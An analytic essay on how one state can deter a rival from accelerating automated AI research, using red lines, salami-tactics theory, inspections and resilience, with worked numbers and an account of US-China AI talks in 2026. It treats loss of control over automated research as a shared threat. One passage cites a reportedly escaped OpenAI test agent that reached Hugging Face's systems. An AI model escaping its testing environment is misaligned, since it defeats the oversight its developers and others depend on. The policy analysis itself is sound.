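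Ten groups played each of four versions. The threshold was either exactly 150 chips or equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, and the loss was either exactly €15 or anywhere from €10 to €20. A computerised spinning wheel settled the uncertain values after everyone had contributed.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. With a known threshold, 18 of the 20 groups avoided the loss. More than half the students gave exactly 15 chips, an equal share of 150 and an obvious number for ten strangers to settle on. With an unknown threshold, all 20 groups suffered the loss. It was certain in 16 of them and at least 80 percent likely in the other four. These groups proposed larger totals, about 167 chips on average, but contributed fewer than 80.

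In a second paper, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the width of the uncertainty. The loss was always €15. An extra €1 chip costs its buyer €0.95, after the €0.05 it pays back, and it reduces the chance of losing €15 by one part in the width of the range. Buying it is worthwhile only if

15/width > 0.95,

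or a width of less than about 16 chips. The theory therefore predicts that groups will cooperate when the threshold is between 145 and 155 and fail when it is between 140 and 160. The results from 500 students came close to that.

| Threshold | Groups sure to avoid the loss, of 10 | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4, and the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
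| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

Barrett and Dannenberg describe a tipping point as a punishment by nature that deters people only if they know fairly well where it is. But *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups facing none.

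These results don't directly test vague red lines. The students failed because each hoped that the other nine would pay. Someone who controlled all ten accounts would have bought 200 chips and been safe, because each €1 chip would have had a net cost of only €0.50 and saved an expected €1.50. B is in this position when it faces A's line, since it alone decides how far to go and it alone is punished. Unlike nature, A can also issue a warning, adjust its threshold or choose a milder punishment.

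The experiments are more relevant to the danger that A and B share, that someone will lose control of automated research at a speed nobody can predict. Each state would like the other to hold back, but two states are still better placed to cooperate than ten students. If two players split the same total loss and the same total return, each would stand to lose €75, and an extra chip would cost its buyer €0.75 on balance. Cooperation could then survive a range as wide as 75/0.75 = 100 chips instead of 16. That range narrows again as more states and companies join the race, or if each bears only a small part of the harm it might cause.

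### Wording state A's announcement

The responses that A planned for line 2 are mild, so they are moderate threats in the model, and vagueness can easily make such threats fail. A should therefore state that line as exactly as it can. Even a drastic response may not be a strong threat, because B may doubt that A would carry it out, so A shouldn't assume that it can safely be vague about lines 3 and 4.

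A can't remove all the vagueness from "three times as fast", but it can say how it will treat doubtful cases. Suppose its estimates of B's speed could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. A could announce that it will ask for an explanation once its estimate reaches 2, because the true figure might then be 3, and impose penalties only once its estimate reaches 4.5, because the true figure is then at least 3. Between those two estimates, B gets the benefit of the doubt. The drawback is that B might run its research at more than four times the unaided speed without a penalty, though that is still well short of line 3.

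A has more reason to be flexible about its responses. It should promise to respond to every crossing it confirms and tell B exactly what the first response will be and how to end it. It can describe later responses only as "further measures", which leaves it free to choose a milder one if the evidence is weak or a crisis is already under way. A could give B the technical details privately, so that it can correct them without appearing to retreat, and publish only the line and the promise to respond. Obama's experience suggests that the published sentence should be short and exact enough for journalists to repeat without changing its meaning.

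## Responding to small steps that each seem too minor to resist

State B can cross line 2 gradually, however precisely state A words its announcement. Suppose B's research ran at 3 times the unaided speed last month and runs at 3.1 times this month. No government would start a confrontation over that increase, and next month's increase will be just as small.

### The logic of salami tactics

In *Salami Tactics* (2021), the political scientist Richard Maass traces the phrase to the late 1940s. The Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed he had beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon one part of their own party after another, like slices of salami. Between states, Maass counts a step as salami tactics only if it is a fait accompli, a deliberate change made without the rival's consent.

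Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) why small steps work. Almost every commitment has a threshold below which it doesn't operate, and usually nobody knows exactly where that threshold is. No state goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. A rival can try a small trespass and call it an accident. If the defender objects, the rival withdraws without embarrassment. Otherwise, it repeats the trespass on a larger scale, using the first as a precedent. The method works best where violations can increase gradually from minor to major, as they can with the speed of research.

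A defender that lets one step pass also signals to the rival that it may let the next one pass. Schelling imagined the United States allowing the Soviet Union to take California and then fighting for Texas. He wrote that the Soviets could complain of a broken promise, because the Americans, by giving up California, had virtually told them they could have Texas too.

Once B has taken a step, A's task changes from deterrence to what Schelling called compellence, making a rival do something rather than refrain from it. A can deter B by making a threat and waiting, but to compel B it has to act first, keep up the pressure until B gives way, set a deadline and specify how far B must retreat. With AI, a full retreat may be impossible, because B's researchers still know how they built a model after B switches it off.

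Salami tactics can also fail. Schelling thought the Soviet Union had misjudged how much the United States would put up with in Cuba, and he suspected that the Korean War began as an incident meant to stay below the American threshold.

### How often states have done it

Single land grabs are common. Maass cites Altman's finding that since the First World War states have gained territory about nine times as often by fait accompli as by coercive threat. The Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, discussing the same research, reports 65 faits accomplis since 1945, compared with four attempts by one state to absorb another by brute force.

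Repeated slicing is much rarer. In Altman's data on territorial gains since 1918, only a handful of peacetime cases resemble it:

- Germany, Bolivia and Paraguay, and Japan and the Soviet Union, all in the 1930s
- India and China, especially from 1959 to 1962
- Vietnam and Cambodia from 1975 to 1979
- Ecuador and Peru, over many decades
- several states in the Spratly Islands, also over decades

Data on gains may understate how often states try salami tactics. Maass treats salami tactics as a policy, so by his definition a state that takes one slice and is then deterred from taking more has still used them. His main case is the American annexation of Florida. In 1810 President James Madison sent an agent to encourage a revolt in Spanish West Florida, and he annexed the district around Baton Rouge a month after rebels seized its fort. American forces took Mobile in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew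 Jackson captured all but one of the remaining Spanish forts in Florida, and President James Monroe claimed that Jackson had exceeded his orders. Spain ceded Florida the next year because it could have lost the rest of its American empire in a war. In return it got a firm border in Texas, but the United States was trying to move that border six years later.

Maass chose Florida and Russia's seizures in Georgia and Ukraine because they closely fit his definition. These cases show how slicing can succeed, but not how often it does.

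States seldom take a second piece of territory after the first, but what this means for AI depends on why. If states stop because borders are salient and a second crossing alarms everyone, repeated small steps should be more common in AI research, which has no borders. They should also be more common if most states stop because they wanted only one particular island or valley, since a faster laboratory reaches the next improvement sooner and has little reason to stop. It would be more encouraging if defenders punished the first grab hard enough to prevent another, but a list of territorial gains isn't enough to tell whether they did.

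The Spratly Islands are probably the closest comparison. States there assert control through patrols and construction, and no physical boundary marks where one state's waters end. Maass suspects that the lack of such boundaries makes accidental escalation more likely at sea and in space.

### A stake of ten slices

An example with invented numbers shows A's difficulty. The stake consists of ten slices, each worth 3 to A, and B takes them one at a time. A can resist at any point, at a loss of 10. Resistance always saves the disputed slice and all the later ones, but A doesn't recover the earlier ones.

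If A judges each slice separately, it will never resist, because it would lose 10 to save 3. Yet the ten slices together are worth 30. If A expects B to take everything that is left, it should compare the loss from resisting with the value of all the remaining slices. Resisting is still worthwhile at the seventh slice, when four remain, worth 12, but not at the eighth, when three remain, worth 9.

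If both states could foresee every later choice, B would stop much sooner. With four slices left, A would resist, so B would not take the next one. With five, six or seven left, A would give way, because it would lose at most three slices before B stopped at four. With eight left, A would resist again, because giving way would mean losing four slices, worth 12. B would therefore take two slices and stop. This result is too sensitive to the cost of resistance to rely on. If resistance cost 13, B would take none, and if it cost 16, B would take four. Real governments don't know each other's costs that exactly.

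The answer also changes if the slices have different values. In automated research, most of the danger probably comes from the last steps, so suppose nine slices are worth 1 each and the tenth is worth 21. A can then wait until the last slice and still gain by resisting.

But waiting is safe only if A can still resist later. James Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1997) studies disputes over things that can make their owner stronger in the next dispute, such as territory. Faster AI research is an extreme case, because B could use it to protect its data centres or improve its weapons. The last two rows of the table assume that each slice B takes makes resistance a quarter more expensive.

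| Value of the slices | Cost of resisting | Last slice at which resistance pays | Value left, against cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten worth 3 | Always 10 | Seventh | 12 against 10 |
| Nine worth 1, then one worth 21 | Always 10 | Tenth | 21 against 10 |
| Ten worth 3 | Rises by a quarter each time | Fourth | 21 against 19.5 |
| Nine worth 1, then one worth 21 | Rises by a quarter each time | Fifth | 26 against 24.4 |

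A's declining strength therefore takes away half the time that it seemed to have when most of the value came last.

### Uncertainty about what the rival wants

The discussion so far has assumed that A knows B will take everything. *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (Powell 1996) models the harder problem that Britain faced in the 1930s, when it was losing power relative to Germany and didn't know how much Germany wanted. The declining state would rather satisfy the rising state's aims than fight if those aims are limited, but would rather fight as soon as possible if they are unlimited. Standing firm early would put it in a stronger position in any war, but would also make an unnecessary war more likely. Powell found that the declining state generally makes a series of concessions, so it can lose a little at a time without being foolish or cowardly at any point.

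The slicing example makes the trade-off concrete. Suppose B will either take all ten slices or stop after the current one, and let *q* be the probability that it will take them all. At slice number *k*, resistance pays when

3 + *q* × 3(10 − *k*) > cost of resisting.

The table gives the lowest *q* at which A should resist.

| Slice B is taking | Cost always 10 | Cost rises by a quarter each time |
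|---|---|---|
| First | 26% | 26% |
| Second | 29% | 40% |
| Third | 33% | 60% |
| Fourth | 39% | 92% |
| Fifth | 47% | Resistance can't pay |
| Sixth | 58% | Resistance can't pay |
| Seventh | 78% | Resistance can't pay |
| Eighth | Resistance can't pay | Resistance can't pay |

Each small step B takes gives A more evidence about B's aims, but A also needs more evidence to justify resisting each time. If A is getting weaker, it may never have enough.

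Gurantz and Hirsch (2017), in *Fear, Appeasement, and the Effectiveness of Deterrence*, argue that even a small violation can reveal large aims and so make a threat to resist it believable. If A has threatened to resist the first small step, B has good reason not to take it if B wants only a little, so if B takes it anyway, B probably wants much more.

Suppose A starts by thinking there is a 10 percent chance that B wants everything. An ambitious B would defy the threat 80 percent of the time, and a B with limited aims 5 percent of the time. If B takes the first slice, the chance that it is ambitious rises to

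0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64 percent.

That is well above the 26 percent A needs, so A would accept a loss of 10 to defend a slice worth 3, and B can work this out in advance. But the reasoning is partly circular. Taking the slice reveals B's ambition only if B believed A's threat. If B thought A was bluffing, B might have taken the slice even with limited aims, so A would learn little.

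In *When to Appease and When to Punish*, Levine and Ohanian (2024) make a case for waiting to punish until a second, larger attack. In their model, a challenger can gain *a* from a small attack and 1 from a larger one that follows. If the defender has committed itself to a penalty of *a* + 1 after the second attack, a challenger that weighs gains against losses won't make the first, so the defender doesn't have to punish the small attack itself.

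Some challengers in the model make the small attack whatever the penalty, but many of them want nothing more. If only three in ten go on to a second, larger attack, a defender that waits has to punish three challengers instead of ten. Letting the small attack pass can then be a sign of strength, because everyone expects a response to the large one. If strong defenders instead punish the first attack to distinguish themselves from weak ones, letting it pass signals weakness.

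Levine and Ohanian give Turkey as an example of a challenger with limited aims. It invaded Cyprus in 1974, met negligible outside resistance, and in the next 49 years attacked neither the rest of the island nor Greece. They put Russia in the opposite group because it took Crimea and later invaded the rest of Ukraine. This classification depends on what challengers eventually did, which a defender can't know at the time. Calling NATO's response to Crimea appeasement is also misleading. Maass describes a series of American and European sanctions, which the Russian prime minister estimated had cost the country more than $100 billion by the end of 2015.

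A more serious problem is the model's assumption that punishing B is no harder for A at the second stage than at the first. If B's research has made B stronger by then, A may have waited for information it can no longer act on.

### Progress that nobody intends as a challenge

Delaney describes how a state could deliberately add computing power slowly and make each training run slightly larger, so that its rival never sees a clear jump. If B makes every run 25 percent larger than the one before, its runs will be more than nine times the original size after ten increases.

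Automation can rise in the same way without anyone planning it. MIRI's David Abecassis expects the speed-up that AI gives researchers to increase smoothly, which would make it hard to justify saying on any particular day that a rival has crossed a line. B would need 13 steps of 10 percent each to go from 3 to 10 times its unaided speed. If A's estimates can be wrong by a factor of 1.5, A couldn't reliably detect any single step.

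Maass's definition of salami tactics requires a deliberate change, so growth that comes from building better products for customers wouldn't count. Schelling's trespasser pretends he crossed the line by accident, but an AI laboratory could often truthfully say it had crossed a line unintentionally.

Gurantz and Hirsch's argument relies on A inferring from a crossing that B is ambitious, and that inference is weaker when B could have crossed for innocent reasons. In the earlier calculation, B crossed the line only 5 percent of the time if its aims were limited. Suppose ordinary growth raises that to 50 percent. A crossing then raises A's estimate that B is ambitious from 10 percent to only 15 percent, which is too low to justify resisting. B can see this, so it has less reason to believe the threat. With these numbers, A's threat to resist the first slice is believable only if B, when its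 aims are limited, crosses less than about a quarter of the time.

More crossings would add to the evidence, but slowly. A crossing multiplies the odds that B is ambitious by 16 if B rarely crosses innocently, but by only 1.6 if innocent crossings are common. A would need about six crossings in the second case to learn as much as from one in the first, even if each were independent. In the slicing example, A can usefully resist no later than the seventh slice, and only if its strength hasn't declined.

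A can still object to the growth without accusing B of hostility, because a loss of control would endanger A whatever B intended. A will often have to object this way, since it can't prove hostility. A already plans to request an explanation as its first response at line 2. That request is useful here because A would learn more from a refusal than from the growth itself.

### Remedies and the weaknesses they bring back

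A cumulative limit counts B's total progress from a fixed date instead of judging each step against the last. If A allows training runs up to twice their size on that date, B's fourth increase of 25 percent breaks the limit, although none of the steps was large. A should tell B that each step it tolerates still counts toward the total. Otherwise B can argue, like the Soviets in Schelling's example, that A has already accepted the earlier steps.

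The limit has to be at a point where A would still want to enforce it. By the time B reaches it, the earlier slices are gone, so A will weigh what it would lose by resisting only against what remains. In the slicing example, a limit at the eighth slice would be an empty threat, as would a limit at the fifth if A's strength is declining. Cumulative limits also have the same problems of salience and precision as before. A limit on the size of training runs is arbitrary, because nothing special happens when a run reaches twice the old size. If A measures the speed of research instead, the limit depends on how fast research would go unaided, which nobody can observe.

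Small automatic penalties let A respond to each slice without a dramatic decision. Suppose each slice is worth 3 to B, and A can impose a penalty that lowers B's payoff by 4 and its own by only 1. B then loses by taking even one slice, and A never has to threaten anything that would lower its own payoff by 10. The penalty should be automatic because officials will be tempted to skip it once the slice is gone, when imposing it gains A nothing.

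Schelling thought steady pressure could work well. In June 1945 French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans, and France announced that it would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Harry Truman withheld supplies from the French army, which depended on them entirely, until it withdrew. Export controls on chips might similarly influence a B that buys chips abroad, but would have much less effect on one that makes its own.

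A rival may also decide to accept the penalties. Maass argues that a state will go ahead despite certain punishment if it wants the gain enough and doubts that anyone can reverse the result, and he thinks this explains Crimea. If A has misjudged B and each slice is worth 5 to B, then B gains 50 from all ten slices and loses 40 in penalties. Schram (2020) gives another reason for caution in *When Deterrence Fails*, which models "hassling", his term for low-level operations that slow a rising state's growth. The rising state doesn't know how good its rival is at hassling, so it doesn't know how fast it can grow without provoking a response. Schram finds that when the rival is better at hassling, the rising state can respond in ways that lead to worse outcomes.

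Automatic penalties are unfair when the evidence that triggers them is wrong. The indicator in the running example gives a false alarm 20 percent of the time, so if A checked monthly, it would punish a compliant B more than twice a year on average. Requiring two independent alarms in the same month would reduce wrongful penalties to about one every two years, but A would also miss more real crossings, so the problem of verification would return.

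Scheduled reviews deal with delay on A's side by requiring officials to assess B's progress every three months, even if nothing alarming has happened since the last review. They should compare B with the original baseline each time. If B's speed-up doubles every six months, it grows by 41 percent between quarterly reviews, which is within A's margin of error, but A could probably see the doubling over two quarters.

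If A holds reviews on a fixed schedule, B can take its largest steps in the weeks just after a review, and fast progress can make the schedule useless. A could hold some reviews without warning. Schelling similarly wrote that an occasional "booby trap placed at random" might protect a commitment whose details are unclear. A reputation for unpredictable reactions might make B more careful about small steps. But if A also imposed penalties at random, B would find it harder to believe that complying would keep it safe.

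A could instead draw its line at a change of kind, such as the removal of human direction from research, since slicing is hardest where no intermediate step exists. But human direction can also fade gradually. If a named person must approve each large training run, for example, an official could satisfy the rule by signing everything. The line would therefore stand out but leave gaps. It would also come late, when A may no longer be strong enough to enforce it.

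For line 2, A would probably do best to combine the first three remedies. It could set a baseline on the day of its announcement and compare its estimate of B's research speed with that baseline every three months. It would ask for an explanation once the estimate reached 2 times the baseline, as it had planned. At 4.5 times, limited chip controls would begin automatically, tighten at each review while B stayed above that level, and end when B came back down. B could keep most of the benefit of ordinary improvements, and A wouldn't have to prove that B meant harm. The schedule would still be too slow if B's speed-up doubled every three months.

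## Agreeing on lines with a rival, and alternatives to threats

State A chose the baseline for line 2 and the schedule of penalties, and it also makes the estimates. State B has agreed to none of this. B may obey anyway out of fear, but it can also dispute every number, and each dispute delays A.

### What an agreement adds to a line

If B has signed a statement that research at three times an agreed baseline needs explaining, it can't later call the figure arbitrary or say it misunderstood. A's response also looks less like aggression to other countries, because A is holding B to B's own promise. The 2015 nuclear deal worked this way when Iran shipped its excess heavy water abroad.

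A and B can agree on a common baseline and a common way to treat doubtful estimates only by talking. A also needs talks, rather than threats, to persuade B to report an accident in B's own laboratory. B would report one more readily if A had promised not to penalise what B discloses.

Advance notice would also make A's indicators more useful. In the running example, one alarm about power use means a 31 percent chance that B has crossed line 2. If half of the false alarms come from new data centres for ordinary services, and B tells A about those beforehand, an unexplained alarm means a 47 percent chance. B could abuse the arrangement by announcing a consumer data centre and doing research in it. If B hid a quarter of the crossings that A would otherwise have caught, the chance would be 40 percent, still higher than without notice, but A would miss more crossings.

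### Talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese presidents agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start a dialogue on AI, and their officials met in Geneva the following May, according to Fudan University. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as mismatched, because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China treated the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States treated them as risk management.

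In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is probably the closest the two countries have come to a shared red line on AI. The line is easy to recognize, and neither government was eager to cross it. But neither can inspect the other's nuclear command system to check that humans are still in control.

The United States and China announced a new dialogue after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Paul Triolo, a consultant, expected the talks to start with basic terms such as "what defines a frontier AI model" (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). In September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other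 of AI incidents that affect national security.

Trump and Xi then met at the White House, and Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, sets out both governments' accounts. The US government announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with an exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about SI incidents. The Chinese government said that the countries could continue their dialogue on AI and prevent its misuse, and that "AI must be kept under human control". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The passages that Lonergan quotes from the Chinese account use "AI", though this may be only a matter of style. Still, two governments that describe the subject differently have more to agree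 on before they can define a threshold in it.

Lonergan points out that the September arrangements include no enforcement or verification and don't restrain either country's AI development. She therefore classes them as confidence-building measures (voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other) rather than arms control.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same article reports that Washington had tightened its controls on advanced chips just before the meeting. Trump rejected global AI regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The day after the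 meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have not agreed on any AI capability threshold. They have a dialogue, an incident channel and a broad principle of human control, but none of these limits how capable an AI system either country may build. Bessent described the principle as a rule for military decisions, whereas A's line 4, which sounds similar, concerns who directs research.

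Part of the difficulty is administrative. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders who endorse talks will get "a channel rather than a process" unless they have agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next steps.

### Safeguards proposed by American and Chinese experts

In September, two participants in a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University went further than their governments in proposing limits on military AI. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* pairs an American and a Chinese view, and AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) summarises them. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important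 infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes red lines against AI that independently decides to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacks nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

These lines forbid certain uses of AI, regardless of how capable it is. That makes them easier to agree on, because a state gives up very little by promising not to let software start a nuclear war. But they are of little help to A, because B could obey all of them and still automate all its research.

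The shared definition of "meaningful human control" that Jiang asks for would help A more. He worries that the two countries could use identical words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy, and A's line 4 has the same problem.

He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University and others doubt the value of the existing hotline, because Chinese officials did not answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Freeman explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. That delay could be disastrous in an automated cyber exchange that lasts minutes. It would hardly matter at line 2, because A's cycle of detection and response takes months.

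### How Chinese officials and scholars discuss limits

China's foreign ministry assigns AI to its arms control department, which also handles nuclear weapons. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June that military AI could raise the risk of miscalculation and that weapons should stay under human control. AsiaOne also reports China's view that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers.

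Before the September summit, Asia Times reported that some Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, and expected it to tighten controls further. If B's officials think this way, they will see a limit of 3 times the unaided speed as an attempt to hold B back, especially if A is ahead.

Scholars at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy are more sympathetic to talks but have modest expectations of them. One contribution published by the center calls sweeping frameworks unrealistic and recommends small, practical steps, citing Cold War hotlines as one model. Another calls it regrettable that the renewed dialogue lacks a clear public agenda, which leaves the United States to shape many of the proposed items. To show why contact matters, it cites an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing into the systems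 of Hugging Face, another AI company.

MAIM's best-known critics write from American institutions, so Chinese opinion of it is harder to judge. RAND's Mazarr says most reports agree that Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They regard the competition as gradual and think that applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, writes that Beijing might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, then copy what it could through espionage and put the technology to use faster. If China had that plan, it would have little reason to sabotage American projects it meant to copy. It would also have little to fear from an American threat against a sprint to AGI, because it wouldn't be attempting one.

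### Threats as a way to obtain inspections

Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect violations and stop them. They expect deterrence to begin with measures each state can take alone, mainly espionage and sabotage, and to develop into international verification. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade B to let inspectors in.

This is the plan that MIRI's David Abecassis called circular, since the threat can't work without the inspections it is meant to win.

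Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably reply that A's intelligence service, if capable, can already learn a great deal because security at most AI laboratories is remarkably lax. A could use that rough knowledge to enforce a rough line against flagrant activity, and talk with B about what else would provoke a response. If inspections followed, A could commit itself to earlier and finer lines. But laboratories can improve their security, and threats of sabotage give them a reason to do so.

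A could also get out of the circle by attaching its first penalty to B's refusal of an inspection, which A can see, unlike the speed of B's research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inspection would expose secrets worth 4 units to B, and that refusing one would bring chip controls that take 10 units from B. B would let the inspectors in if it had complied. If it had crossed the line, it would refuse, because the inspectors would find out and it would lose both the secrets and the chips. A's threat therefore works without any knowledge of the research, and a refusal is itself evidence that B has crossed the line.

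The strength of that evidence depends on how many innocent states would also refuse. Of the 260 alarms in the running example, 80 were real and 180 were false. Assume B always refuses if it has crossed the line.

| Share of compliant cases in which B admits inspectors | Refusals after a real crossing | Refusals after a false alarm | Chance that a B that refuses has crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80 | 54 | 60% |
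| 20% | 80 | 144 | 36% |

In the second row, A has learned almost nothing, because the chance was already 31 percent after the alarm alone. If Vaynman and Volpe are right about a "dead zone" for arms control, the second row is the realistic one. A should therefore ask first to count chips, which exposes less.

Abecassis would call a demand of this kind blackmail, and he has a point. Most of the alarms are false, so A would usually be threatening a state that had done nothing wrong. A could soften the demand by offering something in return, such as easier access to chips for any site that admits inspectors. Mueller notes that rewards work best when they are continuous and depend on good behaviour. Iran received sanctions relief on those terms.

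### When restraint needs no threat

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the US and China. Root's models usually end in mutual sabotage unless he includes the risks that both countries share. Which conclusion applies can depend on the size of those shared risks.

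In an invented example, each state gets 3 units if both restrain themselves and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state that races also adds a risk *r* of a catastrophe that takes 20 units from each state. If the other state restrains itself, racing leaves a state better off only when 4 − 20*r* > 3. If the other state races, joining in leaves it better off only when 2 − 40*r* > −20*r*.

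| Risk added by each racing state | Best choice if the rival restrains itself | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Race | Race |
| 5% to 10% | Restrain | Race |
| Above 10% | Restrain | Restrain |

In the middle row, neither state wants to race unless it expects the other to. Each lacks confidence that the other will hold back, and a threat doesn't provide it. At a risk of 7 percent, A does better by holding back if it is at least 60 percent sure that B will too. Inspections that raised A's confidence from 50 to 70 percent would be enough to make the agreement hold.

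However, governments may not believe the risk is 7 percent, and the states in the example have to agree roughly on its size. If A estimates the risk at 7 percent and B estimates it at 2 percent, B will race whatever A does, and A then has to race too or threaten B.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, sets out a possible full agreement that would halt dangerous advances in capability and leave people free to use today's safe applications. A halt has a clear advantage over graduated lines because it leaves fewer small steps to argue about. But it would also require each state to give up far more than participants in the Shenzhen talks came close to discussing.

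### Resilience in place of red lines

A state can also prepare to withstand whatever its rival builds. Mazarr's version of this approach, Resilient Equilibrium, is based on his forecast that superintelligence will emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", over a longer period than many people suggest and at different times in different fields. No single step would then let one country dominate the others, so none would be worth a war.

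His strategy has four parts:

- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and they coordinate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons.
- The United States learns as much as it can about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, and watches for misuse and loss of control.
- It keeps investing so that it never falls decisively behind.
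- It makes society harder to damage, with better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and dispersed or hidden AI facilities. Mazarr considers this the most important part.

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. Nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, so neither could gain by striking first. MAIM instead relies on a standing threat to strike first.

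He is right about that difference, but parts of his strategy conflict. If both countries hide and disperse their AI facilities, each will know less about the other, yet he wants the United States to know as much as possible. A also couldn't promise to leave B's AI projects alone while threatening to disrupt them at lines 3 and 4.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise put resilience first. (In nuclear strategy, to ride out an attack is to absorb it and still be able to respond.) They propose making the American AI ecosystem harder to disrupt and developing counters to whatever AI-enabled weapons a rival produces. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep leaders' options open afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

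This strategy is very attractive because A wouldn't have to know whether B's research ran at 2 or 4 times its unaided speed, which A has had great trouble finding out. But it would do nothing to stop B from losing control of its research, and A would have to prepare for the result without knowing what it would be.

Mueller also sorts the ways to avert an attack on AI projects into three approaches.

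| Approach | How it discourages an attack | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt | Defends, hides, hardens or duplicates facilities, or weakens the attacker beforehand | The state pays in advance, and an attacker can choose whatever it left unprotected |
| Threaten and respond | Makes an attack too costly | The attacker may doubt the threat or expect to stay anonymous |
| Reassure and reward | Makes leaving the projects alone more attractive | Trust builds slowly, and either side can withdraw the rewards |

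Mueller writes from the point of view of a state that others might attack, so in the running example these are B's options against A. Each data centre that B hides or duplicates weakens A's threat of sabotage. A state can't pursue all three approaches fully at once, because it can't both protect its projects and leave them exposed as a sign of good faith. Mueller prefers measures that do little to alarm a rival, such as backup capacity and a better ability to trace attacks. He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do in war, though he admits that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to do so.

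### Whether gradual progress makes threats unnecessary

If Mazarr's forecast is correct, A has time to notice each step, ask about it and see whether a mild response works. Graduated deterrence would then be easier to carry out, but also less necessary, because A could answer most steps by improving its own defences. B would also find A's threats harder to believe, since no single step would do A much harm.

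But gradual progress can still be fast. If B's speed-up doubles every three months, B reaches line 3 soon after line 2. Suppose A follows the same path three months behind B. B's lead is worth about four and a half months of unaided research at line 1 and two and a half years at line 3. A could safely ignore the lead at first and later find it alarming, even though A is still only three months behind.

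Mazarr would answer that research turns into power slowly, because people still have to validate discoveries and manufacture goods, which can take years. This is a good argument about tanks and missiles, but it is weaker for cyberattacks, which need no factory, and it doesn't apply to a loss of control inside B's laboratory.

Uneven progress causes a different problem for A. If AI makes programming ten times as fast and biology no faster, "three times as fast" describes neither field. A could draw a separate line for each field, but it would have more lines to watch and less reason to enforce each one.

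A could decide how much to rely on threats by how quickly B's speed-up is growing. While the speed-up doubles once a year, A can rely mostly on resilience, talks and inspections. If the doubling time falls to six months, A should have its penalties ready. Once it falls to three months, penalties at line 2 will probably come too late, so A has to watch the doubling time as closely as the speed-up itself.

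### What exercises have found

Nobody has tried any of this between real governments, so much of the evidence comes from games. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, even physical strikes did not halt AI development. This is evidence against sabotage as a way to deny B success, but the organisers decide what sabotage achieves in the game, so the result may partly reflect their assumptions.

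RAND has run a larger series, the "Day After AGI" exercises, and *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes their design. Participants receive a scenario that is both an acute crisis for the United States and a sign of where AI is heading, and they discuss it with someone who plays the national security adviser. RAND's Girven reports 52 sessions over a year, drawn from nine scenarios and totalling more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per session at two hours a session. The format is well suited to finding gaps in American preparations, but much less to learning how China would react to an American threat.

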